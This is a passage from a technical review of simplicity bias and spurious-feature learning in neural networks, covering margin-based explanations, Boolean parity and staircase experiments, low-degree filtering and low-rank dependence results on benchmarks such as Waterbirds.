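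Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the solution that training converges to. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Using only the bird takes a weight of 1. Using the water takes a weight of $1/B$, whose square is 0.01, but the model must then use the noise to correct $k$ mismatched examples. With $d$ inputs, that adds about $4k/d$ to the squared size of the weights. For 10 mismatched examples and 300 inputs, the total is about 0.14, compared with 1 for the bird, so the solution with the smallest weights uses the water and memorises the exceptions.

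They prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the water than on the bird if $k$ is small enough and both $B$ and $d$ are large enough. But the constants in the proof require $d$ to be more than 100,000 times $k$, whereas in their experiment it is about three times $k$. The evidence for tasks of ordinary size therefore comes only from the experiment.

Their remedy, margin control, uses losses that fall as an example's margin grows to a set point and rise beyond it, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the linear task, with fewer inputs than training examples, only the bird feature can provide equal margins, because the water feature's contribution changes sign on mismatched examples and the noise varies between examples. Spectral decoupling is one of these losses, and its objective produces equal margins.

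Puli and colleagues tested four such losses on Waterbirds. Ordinary training reached 70.8% on the worst group, while the four losses reached 75.9% to 80.5%, with spectral decoupling the highest. When the settings were chosen without background labels, the losses reached 74.5% to 78.7%, against 69.1% for ordinary training. These are averages over only two runs. The losses also had separate settings for waterbirds and landbirds, so part of the gain may come from correcting for the shortage of waterbirds. On CelebA, ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate and weight decay reached 72.8%, against 81.4% for spectral decoupling. Much of the 43-point gain that Pezeshki and colleagues reported may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

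The two explanations are more similar than the dispute suggests. With very little weight decay, the solution that Pezeshki and colleagues analyse approaches the max-margin classifier, and in both accounts the model favours stronger features because they need smaller weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make the connection explicit for linear models. They rescale the data so that every direction has equal variance, which removes the advantage of strong features. Finding the max-margin classifier on the rescaled data is then equivalent to minimising the sum of squared margins while keeping each margin at 1 or more, which favours equal margins.

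Neither account covers every shortcut. In Puli and colleagues' task, equal margins lead the model to rely on the bird because the bird's coordinate has the same size in every example, whereas real birds vary. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on clusters of examples with some spread within each cluster. They trained with squared error, so the gradient did not fade as it does with cross-entropy. When the spread was substantial, features of the larger clusters still received more weight. They also showed that a shortcut can dominate the decision boundary even when training controls the margins, and concluded that the preference for large margins is not the only major cause of shortcuts.

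### What happens to the exceptions

The gradient shrinks only for examples that the shortcut classifies correctly. If the network relies on the background, a gull in a bamboo forest has a negative margin, so its gradient weight is above 0.5. Whether gradient starvation lasts depends on what the network learns from such exceptions.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that spurious correlations are most harmful when the network also memorises training examples. In Waterbirds, for example, a network can bring its training loss to zero by using the background to classify most images and memorising the exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. This leaves no training signal for learning about the birds themselves.

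Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the opposite in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each input was five whole numbers between 0 and 19. The label was whether their sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut matched the label in half of the training examples, and so carried no information, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the true rule. When it matched in 90%, 23 of the 30 learned the rule at some point in training. The examples where the shortcut matched the label then contributed almost no gradient, and the exceptions contributed about 17 times as much. Among one-layer networks with a single head, the same change reduced the number that learned the rule from 10 of 30 to none.

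Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis. Their training set also had about 1,600 exceptions at the 90% setting, far more than Waterbirds has, which probably made them harder to memorise. Still, a network with enough capacity can evidently learn the true rule once the shortcut has saturated. The late rise of the digit that Li and colleagues saw on Colored MNIST is similar.

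### Kernel directions in a photograph

One can compute strength for a photograph without first deciding what its features are, unlike a count of straight pieces. But it is hard to know what the computed features depict. They are directions of a kernel at the start of training, before the network has learned anything about birds or water, and the decomposition forces them to be at right angles. One direction may mix water, sky and plumage, while the difference between gulls and sparrows may be spread over hundreds of directions.

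There is some evidence that the strongest directions follow the background. Lim and colleagues mapped which pixels mattered to each kernel feature of a small convolutional network, and on Waterbirds the top features focused on the background. But a feature that responds to background pixels does not necessarily separate water from land, and somebody still has to interpret the maps.

The theorem also handles only two features at a time. Pezeshki and colleagues expect the same reasoning to extend to many features, pair by pair, but the effects of many pairs may not add up. If water suppresses the learning of plumage, and plumage suppresses the learning of bill shape, stronger water could indirectly help the network learn bill shape. The assumption of slight overlap also fits Waterbirds poorly, because thousands of its photographs share the same few kinds of scene.

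Finally, real networks change their features as they train. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that in vision models the earlier layers mostly help to encode the spurious feature, while the later layers forget the core one. This cannot happen in the kernel regime, where a network may ignore a feature but never loses it. In Du's experiment on MNIST-CIFAR, retraining the last layer recovered only part of the neglected information, which also suggests that real networks can lose features. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the kernel regime and ran their experiments on ordinary networks for that reason. Spectral decoupling succeeded in those experiments, but this does not confirm their theorem, because Puli and colleagues' explanation predicts the same result.

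For text, *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) replaces the initial kernel with the curvature of the loss around a solution. It argues that transformers learn syntax before meaning because the loss curves more steeply along the directions that encode syntax, which makes the gradient larger there. The paper calls this gradient starvation, but its calculation approximates the loss by a quadratic function, and for a given step size, gradient descent on a quadratic makes progress along each of these directions independently of the others. The calculation can therefore explain why a network learns meaning slowly, but not why learning syntax would slow the learning of meaning.

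## Boolean functions of rising complexity

A feature can also be hard to learn because it depends on a combination of inputs, each of which gives little information alone. Researchers can control this difficulty exactly with Boolean functions, which take a string of bits, each 1 or −1, and return 1 or −1. Researchers also use these functions to study what networks with random weights compute, but this section is about which functions networks learn first during training.

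### Parity, degree, staircase and sensitivity

The parity of a set of bits is their product, which is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Every Boolean function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities,

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the bits. If the bits are independent and evenly split between 1 and −1, different parities are uncorrelated, and the weight $\hat f(S)$ is simply the correlation between the function and that parity. The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest parity with a nonzero weight. Its sensitivity is the average number of bits whose flip changes the output:

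$$I[f]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big]=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped.

The majority of three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$, so it correlates 0.5 with each bit. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so its sensitivity is 1.5. The parity of two bits, $x_1x_2$, correlates with neither bit. Flipping either bit always changes the parity, so its sensitivity is 2.

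Gradient descent learns the majority more easily than the parity, although the majority uses more bits and has a higher degree. When the starting weights are small, the early gradient on a bit's weight depends mainly on how well that bit correlates with the label. Each bit in the majority correlates with the label, so its weight gets a steady gradient. No single bit in the parity does, so the gradients cancel across examples, as they did for the symmetric slab in Shah and colleagues' proof, and the network has to learn from small random imbalances.

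A network can still learn a function of many bits fairly easily if the function contains smaller parities to start from. The staircase function $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1\cdots x_d$ has this structure. Once a network has a hidden unit that is active only when $x_1=1$, the term $x_1x_2$ equals $x_2$ wherever that unit is active, so learning the second term is about as easy as learning the first. The time to learn a staircase grows polynomially with $d$, while the time to learn a parity of $d$ bits grows exponentially.

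Taking the sign of the sum turns a staircase into a label. With three bits, the resulting function has a sensitivity of 2, the same as the parity of two bits, but its correlation with $x_1$ is 0.5. Sensitivity is therefore an imperfect guide to how easily gradient descent learns a function.

### A Boolean version of Waterbirds

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measure a feature's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. Their dataset is a Boolean version of Waterbirds. Some bits are inputs to a core function, which determines the label, others are inputs to a spurious function, and the rest are irrelevant. With probability $\lambda$, they draw an example from the inputs on which the two functions agree, and otherwise from those on which the functions disagree. So $\lambda$ is the predictivity of the spurious feature, which carries no information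 about the label when $\lambda = 0.5$.

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.9. One task pairs a spurious parity of 4 bits with a core parity of 10, and another pairs staircases of 7 and 14 steps. The construction requires balanced functions, but about 60% of the 14-step staircase's labels are 1 because its sum can be zero, which counts as 1. The network has two layers and a width of 100. It receives fresh examples at every training step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions.

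To see what the network relied on, Qiu and colleagues correlated its answers with each function on inputs where the two functions agree only half the time. They also retrained only the last layer to predict one of the functions, which shows whether the hidden layer still contains that feature.

Simpler spurious functions delayed learning of the core function more, but even a spurious function almost as complex as the core one caused some delay. Raising $\lambda$ made little difference up to about 0.8, after which the training time rose steeply. The network still learned the core function eventually, even at $\lambda = 0.99$.

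The hidden units split into two groups, one with large weights on the spurious bits and the other with large weights on the core bits. When $\lambda$ was high, the spurious group remained after the network had learned the core function, but when $\lambda$ was about 0.6, it faded. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced the network's reliance on the spurious group. In the parity task, the ratio of the average last-layer weight on core units to that on spurious units rose from 1.58 to 57.

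Qiu and colleagues report the same separation in image networks, but their evidence is weak. On Waterbirds, a last layer retrained to recognise birds relied on 135 units and one retrained to recognise backgrounds relied on 72, with 6 in common. The original classifier used 1,622 units. Random selections of 135 and 72 units from 1,622 would also share about 6, so the overlap does not show that training had separated the features.

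### Why the spurious parity comes first

In the theory for parities, a hidden unit that starts with equal weights on all $n$ bits is active when most of them are 1, so it computes a majority. A majority of many bits contains a little of every parity with an odd number of bits. Its weight on a parity of $k$ bits, $\xi_k$, shrinks roughly like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. If the label is a parity of $c$ bits, multiplying it by one of those bits leaves the parity of the other $c-1$, so the push on that bit depends on $\xi_{c-1}$. Compared with the push on an irrelevant bit, the initial pushes on a spurious bit and a core bit are

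$$\left(\lambda-\tfrac12\right)\left|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\right|\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\left|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\right|,$$

where $s$ and $c$ are the numbers of spurious and core bits.

With 21 bits in total, a spurious parity of 4 bits, a core parity of 10 bits and $\lambda=0.9$, the push on the spurious bits is about 16 times larger than the push on the core bits. If the spurious parity had 8 bits instead, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 0.82 for the spurious bits to get the larger push. Counting straight pieces doesn't show how much extra predictivity would offset a given difference in complexity. The formula can also be applied before training starts, but it covers only the first step and only parities.

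Suppose the network has now learned the spurious function and nothing else. The best it can do is to be 90% confident, because the spurious function is right 90% of the time. Examples that match the shortcut then have a gradient weight of 0.1, and the exceptions have a weight of 0.9. Averaged over both kinds, the push towards the core function is

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

times what it would be without the spurious correlation. This factor is 0.64 when $\lambda$ is 0.8, 0.36 when it is 0.9 and 0.04 when it is 0.99. An imperfect shortcut therefore starves the core feature of gradient without cutting it off completely, which fits both the steep rise in training time above 0.8 and the eventual success at 0.99.

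The calculation assumes that the network has already split into separate parts for the two functions, which Qiu and colleagues observed but did not prove. The eventual success also depends on unlimited data. With fixed training sets, many runs on the parity tasks ended with a low core correlation. Waterbirds is closer to that case because its training set is small and fixed.

### Methods that rely on the order of learning

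Several methods assume that networks learn shortcuts first, and use this to try to remove shortcuts when nobody has labelled the backgrounds. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and treats the examples the network misclassifies as the ones where the shortcut fails. It then gives those examples more weight in a second round of training.

This approach suits the parities of 4 and 10 bits, because the network learns the spurious function before it learns any of the core one. When both functions are staircases, the network learns the easy first steps of both at once, so its early mistakes do not single out the exceptions.

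Qiu and colleagues tested four such methods on two harder tasks. One used staircases of 10 and 14 steps, and the other used images in which cats and dogs were the core feature and trucks and cars the spurious one. Ordinary training reached core correlations of 0.56 and 0.375, respectively. The four methods all did worse, scoring between −0.31 and 0.28. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the correlations to 0.62 and 0.55, but balancing the data requires knowing the spurious feature.

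### When low sensitivity misleads transformers

Earlier experiments had shown that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether this tendency can keep transformers from learning the true function. They computed each label from clean bits, then flipped each input bit with probability $p$. They trained the networks on the noisy bits and tested whether the networks had learned the function that produced the labels.

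Transformers did better on some standard functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. When the task was to compute the majority of 5 bits among 20, with 2,000 training examples and modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits among 20 more often than LSTMs.

However, parities and majorities of an odd number of bits are unusual, because the best way to guess their value from noisy bits is to apply the same function to those bits. For most functions, the best guess is a different function with lower sensitivity, since noise blurs fine distinctions. If one bit in five is flipped, the best guess for a large random function has an average sensitivity of about 0.34 per bit, compared with 0.50 for the function itself.

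Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of 10 bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally did not learn the true function, and they did worse as the gap in sensitivity grew. These results alone do not show that simplicity bias was the cause, because any method that minimised error on the noisy data would also have missed the true function.

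So they looked for a function where the noisy data hardly favour the simpler answer. Its output is 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are ones. With $p=0.2$, the best guess from noisy bits is 1 when two, three or four of them are ones. The true function has a sensitivity of 3.5 and the best guess 2.6, but their error rates on noisy data differ by only about 0.4 percentage points. Transformers moved towards the simpler function. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, though only within a narrow range of strengths for that term. (The paper's abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but its formula does the reverse.)

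LSTMs also failed on this task, by memorising the training data, so removing the simplicity bias would not be enough to solve it. The experiment is evidence that transformers prefer simple functions, but it contains no spurious feature, so it bears only indirectly on whether they prefer a spurious feature, such as the sea, to the gull itself. The effect also needs a lot of noise. Peters and colleagues found that below a flip rate of about 10%, the best guess was usually the true function.

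### How data and training time change the result

Which parity a network learns also depends on training time and the number of different training examples. *Sometimes less is more* compares a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers. Each feature is the parity of half of its $d$ bits, and the network has to learn which half. A larger $d$ makes the feature less available, and random errors in the feature make it less predictive.

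With 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but did worse with more data. When every example was new, it failed on features of more than 10 bits. Its accuracy on 18-bit features depended on the number of steps as follows.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps scaled with data | Test accuracy, steps scaled with data |
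|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorised the smallest set and could not fit the largest. In the last two columns, it trains for 1.25 steps per example, so it sees each example about 320 times regardless of set size, and training on the largest set gives a perfect result. The two schedules are identical for 8,000 examples, so the difference of about five points in test accuracy is a rough measure of how much the results vary by chance.

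The paper argues that varied data slow the transformer's learning even when the number of training steps grows with the data. At 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. But test accuracy was 59.7% with the smaller set and 70.2% with the larger, so memorisation probably explains much of the smaller set's higher training accuracy.

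Some datasets combined simple features with a harder but more predictive one. Five simple features of 2, 4 or 6 bits each had a predictivity of 60%, and one feature of up to 14 bits always gave the right label. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, the MLP and the transformer both fitted about 99.9% of the training set. Yet they struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more, except when the simple features had only 2 bits each. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the MLP, but the transformer often did worse. In an easier test, with an 8-bit feature of 85% predictivity and one competing feature, both networks learned to use the more predictive feature when they had at least 80,000 examples.

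On noisy parities, the transformer handled low predictivity better than the MLP did, but low availability worse. But the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two networks were trained with different learning rates and regularisation, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

### From bits to photographs

Marking each pixel of a photograph as light or dark would turn it into bits, but they would be neither independent nor evenly split. Neighbouring pixels usually match, so the parity of two neighbours would nearly always be 1. Uneven bits can also change the order of difficulty. If every bit were 1 three-quarters of the time, the parity of two bits would agree with the first bit 75% of the time, as often as the majority of three evenly split bits agrees with each of its own. Gradient descent would then have an initial signal to learn from.

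A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows the Boolean functions behind "water background" and "gull", so nobody can state their degrees or calculate the initial push towards each. Researchers can estimate sensitivity by altering parts of the input, but this requires a trained network, as does counting the pieces in its boundary, so neither measurement can predict what the network will learn.

Qiu and colleagues argue that their dataset is a good stand-in because learning curves on Waterbirds, a coloured MNIST and MNIST-CIFAR resemble those on the Boolean tasks. But similar curves do not show which function a network is learning. Their Waterbirds results also depend on starting from a network already trained on other photographs, since a network with random starting weights failed to learn the bird at all. The difficulty of learning the bird therefore depends on what the network learned earlier,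 which cannot be determined from a function of the pixels.

Words are closer to bits than pixels are, but the Boolean dataset also requires separate inputs for the core and spurious features, and in sentence pairs these features share words. Qiu and colleagues point out that removing a negative word can change a sentence's meaning, so deleting "never" alters the core feature as well as the shortcut.

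### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, try to extend the idea of low degree to deep networks and real images. They analyse a network whose layers train one after another from very small starting weights. Let $z_\mu$ be the list of outputs that the previous layer gives for example $\mu$, and $y_\mu$ the label, shifted so that the labels average zero. Early in training, and apart from a simple linear term, each layer strengthens the leading eigenvectors of

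$$C=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}y_\mu\,z_\mu z_\mu^{\top}.$$

An eigenvector $v$ with a large eigenvalue, positive or negative, gives a feature $v\cdot z$ whose square correlates strongly with the label. Neural Low-Degree Filtering computes these eigenvectors without gradient descent. It keeps those with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, passes their features through a random nonlinear layer and repeats the calculation on the result.

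If the inputs are bits, the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are the label's correlations with parities of two bits, so the first layer can pick out $x_1x_2$. If the label is a parity of four bits, every entry is zero apart from sampling noise. The first layer then cannot select any of these parities, even though the label is a product of two of them. Dandi and colleagues therefore argue that depth helps when each intermediate step shows up in low-degree correlations with the label. Staircases meet this condition. So does an artificial task with $d$ inputs, on which the method needs roughly $d^{2.5}$ examples, while a method with fixed features needs at least about $d^4$ to do better than guessing.

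On CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into animals and vehicles, the method beat networks with random fixed features. It matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short, but gradient descent did better with more data and longer training. Applied directly to pixels, the method produced colour and edge detectors like those in the first layers of trained image networks. Dandi and colleagues also predicted how many images would be needed for each direction to stand out from sampling noise, and the directions appeared at close to the predicted numbers.

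So the method can compute candidate features from photographs without anyone naming them first. But "degree" now refers to the outputs of the previous layer, so a feature that is complex in one layer can be simple in the next. Like Pezeshki and colleagues' strength, the eigenvalue also mixes predictivity with availability, because doubling a feature's scale quadruples the eigenvalue. Unlike strength, it depends on the labels, so random relabelling would reduce it to noise.

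The theory also leaves out most of the competition between features. The matrix uses the original labels rather than the network's remaining errors, so learning the water does not change the bird's eigenvalue. The two features compete only for a place among the directions that the method keeps. The theory could therefore explain why a network learns the water first, but not why it would then neglect the bird. The CIFAR-10 task has no planted shortcut, so it does not show whether the leading directions on Waterbirds would follow the background. Dandi and colleagues leave three topics for future work: correlations beyond the second order, long training, and attention, which transformers use to process text.

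## Dependence on a few input directions

Neural Low-Degree Filtering searches training data for input directions that help predict the label. Morwani and colleagues instead start from a trained network. They call it simplicity-biased if its predictions depend on only a few input directions, even though the remaining directions contain enough information to classify almost as well.

Let the input $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers. Let $P$ be a projection of rank $k$, a matrix that keeps the part of $x$ along $k$ chosen directions and removes everything else, and let $P_\perp=I-P$ keep what $P$ removes. A network $f$ is biased in this sense if $k$ is much smaller than $d$ and, for two randomly chosen examples $x$ and $x'$,

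$$\Pr\big[\hat y_f(Px+P_\perp x')=\hat y_f(x)\big]\ge 1-\epsilon_1,\qquad |\mathrm{Acc}(g)-\mathrm{Acc}(f)|\le\epsilon_2.$$

Here $\hat y_f$ is the label that $f$ predicts, Acc is accuracy, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small, and $g$ is a second network trained only on $P_\perp x$. The first condition means that replacing everything outside the $k$ directions with another example's values rarely changes the prediction. The second means that the part of the input $f$ ignores is useful for predicting the label. Without this second condition, a network that ignored pure noise would count as biased.

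Suppose the positive examples are the points $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, the only negative example is $(-2,0)$, and the network predicts the sign of the first coordinate. Let $P$ project onto that coordinate. Combining the first coordinate of $(2,1)$ with the second coordinate of $(-2,0)$ gives $(2,0)$, which the network still classifies as positive. The second coordinate alone would also be enough to classify the examples, because it is 0 for the negative example and 1 or −1 for the positive ones. Both conditions therefore hold exactly, with $k=1$.

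This extends Shah and colleagues' shuffling test to features that nobody has named, since $P$ can keep any directions, including mixtures of coordinates. But a model that depends on few directions can still use many features. For example, a linear classifier with two classes depends on a single direction whatever the data, and that direction can combine evidence from the water with evidence from the bird.

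### The theorem for independent features

Morwani and colleagues prove that wide networks with one hidden layer meet the definition on a family of datasets. They assume that the features are independent once the label is known:

$$p(x,y)=r(y)\prod_{i=1}^{d}q_i(x_i\mid y).$$

For waterbirds, this would mean that among photographs with the same label, the shape of the bill gives no information about the background. The coordinates must also meet three conditions:

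- The first coordinate is at least $\gamma$ for positive examples and at most $-\gamma$ for negative ones, with $\gamma\ge 1$, so one cut separates the classes.
- Every other coordinate can be 0 for negative examples and both 1 and −1 for positive ones, so one cut is not enough.
- At least one of these other coordinates still separates the classes perfectly with more than one cut.

The main result is for the rich regime, in which the hidden weights move far enough to learn new features. An earlier theorem had shown that if training converges in this regime, an infinitely wide network ends at the max-margin classifier. Morwani and colleagues prove that on these datasets there is only one such classifier, which simplifies to

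$$f(x)=\frac{\max(0,\,1+\gamma x_1)-\max(0,\,1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}.$$

The other $d-1$ coordinates do not appear in it, however many of them there are.

For the kernel regime, which they call lazy, they prove the result for only one dataset. The first coordinate of each input is $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, and every other coordinate is 1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. When $d$ is large and $\gamma$ lies between 7 and a small multiple of $\sqrt d$, the predicted label again depends only on the first coordinate.

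### Why the linearly separable coordinate takes over

The max-margin classifier maximises the margin on its worst example for a given total size of weights, so weight on one coordinate leaves less for the others. Suppose the data contain the negative example $(-\gamma,0,\dots,0)$ and all the positive examples of the form $(\gamma,\pm1,\dots,\pm1)$. If a hidden unit puts weight on the first coordinate, its input rises by the same amount on all these positive examples. Weight on any other coordinate raises its input on half of them and lowers it on the other half.

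The rises and falls do not cancel completely, because a hidden unit turns negative inputs into zero. But what remains adds less to the margin than the same weight would if placed on the first coordinate. If the negative example counts for half of the average margin and the positive examples share the other half, no unit can contribute more than $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}/4$. Only two units reach this limit, and both use only the first coordinate. A network's output is an average over its units, and its worst margin cannot exceed its average margin, so any use of the other coordinates lowers the largest worst-case margin it can achieve.

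The max-margin classifier depends on which values occur, not how often, so this theorem also covers a lopsided slab, which Shah and colleagues' proof does not. However, the theorem describes the end of training, which a real network may never reach. It also doesn't cover Waterbirds, where the background doesn't separate the classes because of the mismatched photographs.

### Experiments on pretrained features

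Morwani and colleagues passed each photograph through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They kept the ResNet's weights fixed and trained a new network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 output numbers rather than on pixels. They took $P$ from the strongest singular directions of the new network's first-layer weights. The following table gives the results for the rich regime. One of the datasets, Imagenette, is a set of ten fairly easy ImageNet classes.

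| Dataset | Directions in $P$ | Predictions changed by replacing all other directions | Predictions changed by replacing the directions in $P$ | Accuracy of first network | Accuracy of network trained on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6.35% | 47.02% | 93.35% | 91.35% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 12.04% | 89.88% | 79.67% | 71.93% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.78% | 35.96% | 90.29% | 89.92% |
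| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 5.41% | 45.15% | 99.69% | 98.95% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.05% | 99.76% | 72.02% | 69.63% |

On Waterbirds, replacing 2,045 of the 2,048 directions with those from another photograph left about 93% of predictions unchanged. Replacing the other three changed 36% of predictions, about as many as one would expect from swapping the whole photograph, because landbirds are so common that two random photographs have different labels only about 35% of the time. The output scores were less stable than the labels, and replacing the 2,045 directions changed the scores by about a quarter of their size.

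The ranks are low partly because there are few classes. A linear classifier for ten classes needs no more than ten directions, which is the number found for Imagenette. ImageNet is stronger evidence, since 150 directions are far fewer than its thousand classes. Imagenette also meets the second condition only loosely, because the network trained on the remaining directions lost almost eight points of accuracy. The first Imagenette network's accuracy is also strangely low, given that the same pretrained features support 72% accuracy on all thousand ImageNet classes.

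In the kernel regime, the first-layer weights kept a high rank, so Morwani and colleagues had to search for a projection that left the network accurate on $Px$ and uninformative on $P_\perp x$. The result was weaker for Waterbirds, where replacing all but six directions changed 20.74% of predictions.

### Training a second network on what the first ignored

A method called OrthoP also uses the networks in the table's last column. It trains one network, removes from the data the directions that network uses, trains a second network on what remains, and combines the two networks' output scores. Yunis's repeated rounds on MNIST-CIFAR apply a similar idea to the layers inside a network.

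Morwani and colleagues measured the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network avoided. On Waterbirds, this was 14.53% for pairs trained with OrthoP and 2.9% for pairs trained independently. On Imagenette, it was 11.44% and 6.6%, respectively. The OrthoP pairs also kept more of their accuracy when random noise was added to the pretrained features.

That still leaves about 85% of the mistakes on Waterbirds shared by both networks. If one network had used only the background and the other only the bird, they should have failed on largely different photographs, so both probably used much the same mixture of information. Their accuracies can't confirm this, because Morwani and colleagues weighted them to match the proportions of the training set, where a network using only the background would score 95%. Robustness to random noise also doesn't show that a network is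 robust to a changed background.

### Prominent neurons

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove a related result that does not need a linearly separable coordinate. They study networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first the output is close to zero on every example, so all $n$ examples have the same gradient weight of 0.5 and the hidden units train almost independently of one another. Apart from a slight smoothing, the growth of a unit with input weights $v$ depends on

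$$G(v)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\max(0,\,v\cdot x_i).$$

Each unit turns towards a direction where $G$ is high or low, depending on the sign of its output weight, and grows exponentially at a rate equal to the size of $G$ in that direction. Units that reach a direction where the size of $G$ is largest outgrow the others, and Tsoy and Konstantinov call them prominent neurons. The number of directions they occupy depends on the data, not on the network's width. A network with thousands of hidden units therefore behaves like one with a single unit per direction while the weights remain small.

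For example, suppose the points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are positive and $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ are negative, so that no straight line separates the classes. Then $G(v)=(|v_1|-|v_2|)/8$. Among unit vectors, $|G(v)|$ is largest along the two axes and zero along the diagonals, so the prominent neurons point in the four axis directions. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on small clusters around such points, almost all of the units ended up pointing in these directions. They also prove that the pattern lasts to the end of training, assuming it does in a network with only four units. They checked this assumption by experiment.

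These theorems show that networks concentrate on a few directions, but not that they neglect useful features, because the ignored directions need not contain any. Tsoy and Konstantinov came closer to showing neglect by training a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which the digit always matched the class of the photograph. They then mismatched the digits and tested how well a linear classifier could recover the photograph's class from the network's last layer. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

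Longer training made the information harder to use. Between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), a classifier with a small penalty on its weights lost about 8 points of accuracy. A classifier with no penalty lost no accuracy, but its weights were about 50 times larger. The information about the photograph was evidently still there, but much weaker than the information about the digit. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early to preserve such features, though this may reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

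### When a non-linear feature wins

Whether a network learns a feature can also depend on the direction in which the feature lies, as Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, argue. They measure how strongly an untrained network responds to small changes in each direction, averaged over random starting weights and random inputs:

$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_x f_\theta(x)^{\top}\big].$$

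For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top A u$ is the average squared slope of the output along $u$. This value is the same for all directions in fully connected networks, but much larger for some directions than for others in networks with convolution and pooling, such as ResNets. Movahedi and colleagues hypothesise that training changes a network's response mainly in directions where this value was large at the start.

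In one test, the two classes formed concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space. Fully connected networks learned the circular boundary whatever the plane's orientation, but a ResNet-18 rarely did when the orientation was random. In another test, Movahedi and colleagues gave every example two features that each predicted the label perfectly. One was linear, and the other was the distance from the centre of a plane. The plane always lay in directions to which the untrained network responded strongly. When the linear feature also lay in such directions, the trained network used only the linear feature. As the researchers moved it to directions with weaker responses, the network relied more and more on the distance.

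This means that the theorem for independent features may not hold for ResNets, and that counting straight pieces is not enough to predict which feature they rely on. It does not contradict the theorem, which concerns fully connected networks and holds for any rotation of the data. Movahedi and colleagues also gave CIFAR-10 photographs artificial labels that depended on a single direction. Test accuracy was lower when that direction combined a weak initial response with little variance in the data. The drop was sharper for complicated labelling rules than for linear ones, so the shape of a feature still matters.

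### Which directions, and directions of what

Morwani and colleagues' definition doesn't require a list of features, but it describes a trained network, not the features. The three Waterbirds directions come from the trained network's weights. They show that the network uses few directions, but not why it uses those three or how to predict them.

The functions $G$ and $A$ are more promising for prediction because researchers can compute both before training. However, $G$ applies to networks with one hidden layer and tiny starting weights, and $A$ depends on the architecture but not on the labels. Neither Tsoy and Konstantinov nor Movahedi and colleagues tested their function on Waterbirds.

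Morwani and colleagues do not report whether the three directions represent the bird, the background or both. To find out, one could paste the same gull onto a forest background and measure how far the image's features move along each direction.

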